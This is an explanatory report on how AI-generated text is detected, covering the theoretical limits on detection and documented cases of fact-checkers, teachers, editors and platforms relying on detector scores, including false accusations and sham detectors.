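The total variation distance (TV) measures how much AI text and human text differ statistically. For any set of possible texts, there is some chance that an AI text falls in it and some chance that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all such sets. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

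The texts that a detector flags are one such collection, so the share of AI text it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.5, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 51% of AI text. Averaging this maximum share over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the upper bound on AUROC, which is 0.875 in this case. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as language models got better at imitating people, making even the best possible detector less accurate.

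Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that TV increases with the amount of text the detector gets. Unless AI and human writing are identical, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate. If a phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, TV for one sentence is 0.2, and the maximum AUROC for a detector relying on that phrase is 0.68. With 25 independent sentences, TV rises to about 0.69 and the maximum AUROC to 0.95. With 100, the maximum is above 0.99. Sentences in a real essay aren't independent, which slows the gain.

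Both results are mathematically sound, and their practical effect depends on how large TV is for the texts people submit. TV is still large for text that a chatbot writes from scratch. Pangram's lowest AUROC in the Chicago test was 0.998, on restaurant reviews averaging about 130 words, which implies a TV of at least 0.93. Style imitation hasn't eliminated the difference either, since Pangram and GPTZero caught about 90% of Epoch AI's imitations with no false positives.

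Nakajima and Mizuno trained a classifier on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and it caught 97.4% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The rewrites were therefore still easy to tell from human abstracts. Pangram failed on them because its version hadn't learned the difference, not because it had reached the theoretical limit. For now, out-of-date training seems to limit detectors more than any growing similarity between human and AI prose.

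Sadasivan's bound matters more for human writing that a chatbot has polished. If the chatbot fixes only a few commas, the result is nearly identical to the human draft, so the total variation distance (TV) is close to 0, and a single essay may be too short for Chakraborty's argument to help.

More text does not necessarily protect an honest student either. The theorem is about how AI writing differs from human writing in general, but a teacher has to judge one person. If a student's natural style resembles a chatbot's, each additional essay adds more of the same misleading evidence and raises the detector's confidence score for the wrong answer.

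## Who relies on text detectors, and what happens when they are wrong?

The best-documented users of Hive's text score are fact-checkers, who have run fake celebrity news through it. No published case has turned up of a school, employer or editor accusing someone of using AI because of that score. The documented disputes with students and writers involve other detectors.

### Hive and the fact-checkers

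Lead Stories, an American fact-checking website, used Hive's text detector in at least three articles about stars who had supposedly snubbed "woke" film companies. In *NO Record Michael Jordan Rejected $400 Million Offer from Disney*, Clarke (2024) ran the Jordan story through the detector and got a score of 99.9%. Clarke noted that the story cited no sources and mixed typefaces in its headline, a common trick for evading plagiarism detectors. A news search found no credible report of the offer.

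Clarke's article led with the AI score, which was the least useful part of the evidence because a story can be true or false whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. About a week earlier, O'Rourke (2024) had rated the claim false in *Space Sham*, written for the fact-checker PolitiFact, after tracing it to a self-described satire site.

Lead Stories (2024) reported the same 99.9% for a story about the actor Keanu Reeves, and again found no news coverage to support it. The fact-checkers also ran the author's description of himself as a satirist through Hive's detector, and reported that it was AI-generated too. That report is the closest thing to a personal accusation based on Hive's text score. Author biographies are usually only a few sentences long, which makes any detector's result less reliable.

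The third check, Lead Stories' *Denzel Washington Did NOT Refuse To Work For Disney's 'Woke Cinematic Universe'* (2023), compared two websites' rewrites of a satirical story. The rewrites were equally false, but Hive's detector rated one 99.9% likely to be AI-generated and the other more likely to be human-written.

Fact-checkers also cite Hive for pictures and video, and these cases can easily be mistaken for uses of its text detector. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Giant Sea Worm Emerging Behind Cruise Ship Is AI-Generated* (2026) cites a Hive score of 99.9%, but that score is for video. Duke (2025), in *Story About 'Foster Child Lily Tran' Getting Into Stanford*, used Hive only on the photo and ran the text through another company's detector, JustDone. A New York Times test, reprinted in The Star as *I tested a popular AI slop detector. It felt empowering*, found that Hive Detect passed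 nine of 21 AI-generated images as real, but the test didn't cover Hive's text detector.

In its documentation, Hive suggests that platforms use its text detector to enforce site-wide bans on AI-generated text. That is hard to reconcile with its launch advice to use the detector only for screening. A teacher can talk to each student whose essay is flagged, but a platform that receives a million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them, even at the 1% false positive rate from Hive's own test. Moderators could review each flag before removing anything, but they would often have only the text to go on, and Durham's experienced markers did little better than chance when judging from text alone.

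### Students

*AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation by Davalos and Yin (2024), gives the fullest account of student cases. It cites a survey of more than 450 teachers, about two-thirds of whom said they regularly used an AI checker.

Moira Olmsted was taking online courses at Central Methodist University to become a teacher when, in autumn 2023, she got a zero for a short reading summary. Her professor said that a detector, which Olmsted says was Turnitin's, had judged the work likely AI-generated, and that a detector had flagged her writing at least once before. Olmsted replied that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way that software might mistake for a chatbot's. The university changed the grade, but the professor warned her that another flag would be treated like plagiarism.

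That warning gave the detector more authority after a disputed result than it had before. If Olmsted's natural style triggered the first flags, it would probably trigger more, and the new flags would add almost no evidence. She began recording her screen while she wrote and worked in Google Docs to keep a history of her changes.

Ken Sahib, a multilingual student at Berkeley College in New York, also got a zero for a reading summary. His teacher wrote that "every tool I tried" had given the same result, and added, "You know what you are doing." In the email, as Davalos and Yin quote it, the teacher doesn't name the tools. Their agreement would be strong evidence if the detectors were good and their errors unrelated. But nine of the 30 free detectors in the South African test flagged every human-written essay, so a teacher could easily find several that agreed and were all wrong. Sahib eventually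 passed the course, though he says he and the teacher barely spoke afterwards.

Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, received the heaviest penalty. Turnitin flagged her essay, a disciplinary hearing found that she had cheated, and she says the university put her on academic probation for a year. Stevens insisted that she wrote the essay herself and used only Grammarly's standard spelling and grammar checks. Businessweek found that those checks barely changed an essay's AI score, whereas Grammarly's "improve" command could turn a 100% human result into a 100% AI one. This doesn't contradict Stevens, because Turnitin could have wrongly flagged her prose even if Grammarly didn't affect the score, but the published facts don't establish who was right.

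Businessweek also tested GPTZero and Copyleaks on 500 application essays that Texas A&M University had received in summer 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of them, sometimes with nearly 100% certainty. They flagged about 27 (9%) of 305 essays from the following summer. If the error rate was the same in both years, three to six of those 27 applicants had written their own essays. Most of the flags would be correct, but an admissions officer who rejected every flagged applicant would still reject several unfairly.

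Detectors can also harm students who are never accused. Nathan Mendoza, a chemical engineering student in San Diego, told Businessweek that he checks his work in GPTZero before handing it in. He says he now spends most of his time on an assignment changing the wording to avoid a false flag, and that the changes often make the writing worse.

### Newsrooms and platforms

The strongest journalistic use of a text detector so far is probably an investigation by the Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit, into the news site The Wire by Acutus. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, it began when Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, received emailed questions from a "Michael Chen". Calvin found no trace of such a reporter at the site. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, put the email through Pangram, which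 flagged it as AI-generated.

Johnston then had the site's archive of 94 articles scanned. The scan rated 69% of them fully machine-generated and another 28% partly so, about 91 articles in total. Even a detector with a 5% false positive rate would be expected to flag only about five of 94 human-written articles. A few verdicts could be wrong without changing the conclusion.

But Johnston didn't have to rely on the scan, because the site's public code provided direct evidence of how the articles were made, which a detector can't do. The code contained an editorial dashboard with a "Generate Story Draft" button, and its records showed how software had reviewed each article. The software had marked 42 of the 94 as needing revision, and the site had published them anyway.

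Scans of individual opinion columns have led to less clear-cut disputes. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reported that Pangram rated a Washington Post guest column by Dartmouth's provost 100% AI-written. The provost replied that the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT "to refine a few arguments" and check the grammar. If so, the scan correctly detected a chatbot's involvement, but "100% AI-written" was a poor description of how he had worked.

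A detector's verdict on a piece of writing can also change from one run to the next. Researchers using Pangram had labeled three Wall Street Journal op-eds as partly or wholly AI-generated, and the journalist James Taranto later ran them through Pangram again. Requarth recounts in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that one went from "mixed" to 100% human, another from "AI" to 44% AI, and the third from "mixed" to 100% AI. Taranto concluded that this inconsistency discredits any accusation based on Pangram. That goes too far, since a software update or a slightly different copy of the text could explain the changes. But a better verdict later is little comfort to a writer whose reputation suffered because of an earlier one. The second op-ed's writer told Taranto that he doesn't use AI at all.

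Sometimes a detector's flag leads to rejection before anyone investigates. Jennifer Farr, a Canadian public relations director, pitched an op-ed to a leading publication, and the editor turned it down after a detector flagged it. In *My op-ed was flagged as AI. It wasn’t*, Farr says she and her client wrote it together during a video meeting while she shared her screen. An editor can reject an op-ed for almost any reason, so the standard of proof needn't be as high as in a disciplinary hearing, but a phone call to the client, who could have confirmed Farr's account, might have settled the question.

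More editors will probably face such decisions. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, has launched a tool that checks articles with Pangram and other detectors inside a newsroom's publishing software. In its survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 63.5% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use, according to AOP.

On 21 July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack introduced a button that lets readers run any post, comment or reply longer than 100 words through Pangram, an AI-text detector (Centers, 2026, *Can you trust a machine to decide if a human wrote this?*). Substack's co-founder Chris Best argued that readers deserve to know whether a person wrote what they are reading. Centers accepts that concern but objects that the button makes every writer a suspect.

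The length limit excludes the very short texts on which detectors do worst, but a prolific writer can still be falsely flagged if a hostile reader scans everything. Pangram advertises about one error in 10,000. If errors are independent, a writer with 200 human-written posts has a 2% chance of at least one false flag at that rate, and a 33% chance at 0.2%, the highest rate compatible with Pangram's clean record in the Chicago test. Someone who saw only a screenshot of the one flagged post wouldn't know that the other 199 had passed.

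### Sham detectors

Some products sold as detectors appear not to detect anything. AFP's fact-checkers tested three websites, JustDone, TextGuard and Refinely, for *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanize' scam*, using human-written passages in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English. All three returned high AI scores, even for a passage from a 1916 Hungarian classic and for nonsense. They then offered to "humanize" the text for a fee, up to $9.99 at JustDone. JustDone and Refinely seemed to work without an internet connection, which suggests their results may have been scripted.

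JustDone told AFP that its free version uses a lighter model and "may provide less precise results". TextGuard said its results were accurate within its own technology. Neither reply explains why nonsense should score as AI-generated. The OECD's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse Human Content, Enable Extortion* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the affair as actual harm rather than a mere risk. (The entry's own summary carries the label "AI generated".)

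Pro-government influencers in Hungary circulated screenshots of JustDone scores as evidence that AI had written an opposition campaign document. Professional fact-checkers had trusted the site too. Duke took its text verdict on the Lily Tran story from JustDone, and Lead Stories (2025) cited JustDone's finding that 88% of a story about Elon Musk and Netflix was AI-generated. When AFP tested JustDone, the site also gave a score of 88% to a human-written report on the US-Iran war. Lead Stories had also searched for other coverage of the Musk deal and found none, so its case against the story didn't depend on the score.

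### Can a score count as evidence?

Critics object that an accused writer can't inspect or rebut a score. A plagiarism report shows the passage a student supposedly copied, and the student can look it up, but an AI score has no source to check. Hive's detector can indicate which chunk of an essay scored high, but it gives no reason that the student could dispute. Olmsted could only offer another explanation for her style, and Sahib's teacher wrote as if the matter were already settled.

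Defenders reply that people judge worse without software. The Durham markers' results support this, as does a case in Press Gazette's *AI in journalism*. An editor at the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column in April 2026 because nothing about it seemed unusual, and grew suspicious only when the author sent an invoice in a different name. But a teacher often has more information than the Durham markers had. Adam Lloyd, an English professor at the University of Maryland, told Businessweek that he knows his students' writing and prefers to talk to them when something seems off. His method may work better than blind marking, though nobody seems to have measured how often his suspicions are right.

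Defenders also argue that a score can fairly start an inquiry. One did in the Acutus investigation and, on a smaller scale, when the New York Times columnist messaged a LinkedIn user whose post Pangram had flagged, and the user admitted using AI. In both cases, the score led someone to look for evidence that could have proved it wrong. By Farr's account, her editor treated the flag as conclusive.

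Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is probably "a pretty solid tool" for estimating how much of a large collection is AI-generated, but that he is extremely worried about its use in individual cases. A low score also doesn't reliably show that a person wrote the text. Mantzarlis created 588 AI-generated samples to exploit Pangram's weaknesses, such as rhyme and archaic language, and it labelled 86% of them human.

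Corroboration can make a weak flag much more useful. Take the earlier example based on Durham's error rate, in which a detector flags 100 AI-written essays and 120 honest ones. Suppose the teacher asks all 220 students for their document's version history, and that 90% of the honest students but only 20% of the others can produce a convincing one. (These two percentages are invented.) The results would be:

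| | AI-written | Honest | Share AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing history | 20 | 108 | 16% |
| No convincing history | 80 | 12 | 87% |

Of all the flagged essays, 45% were AI-written. Asking for each essay's writing history separates most of the honest students from the rest, but 12 of them still have nothing to show, perhaps because they wrote offline or on paper. A missing history therefore doesn't prove cheating by itself. A patient student can also fake a convincing history by retyping a chatbot's essay and adding a few false starts.

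An interview tests whether the student can explain the argument and the choices behind it. A student who used a chatbot but understood its answer might do well, and a nervous honest student might do badly. Drafts and notes help most when they contain ideas that changed or sources the student later dropped.

The Reuters Institute also suggests comparing a reporter's disputed work with older articles to see whether the style has changed. A teacher could go further and run the same detector on something the student wrote under supervision. If the detector flags that too, its result for the disputed essay is very weak evidence that the student used AI.
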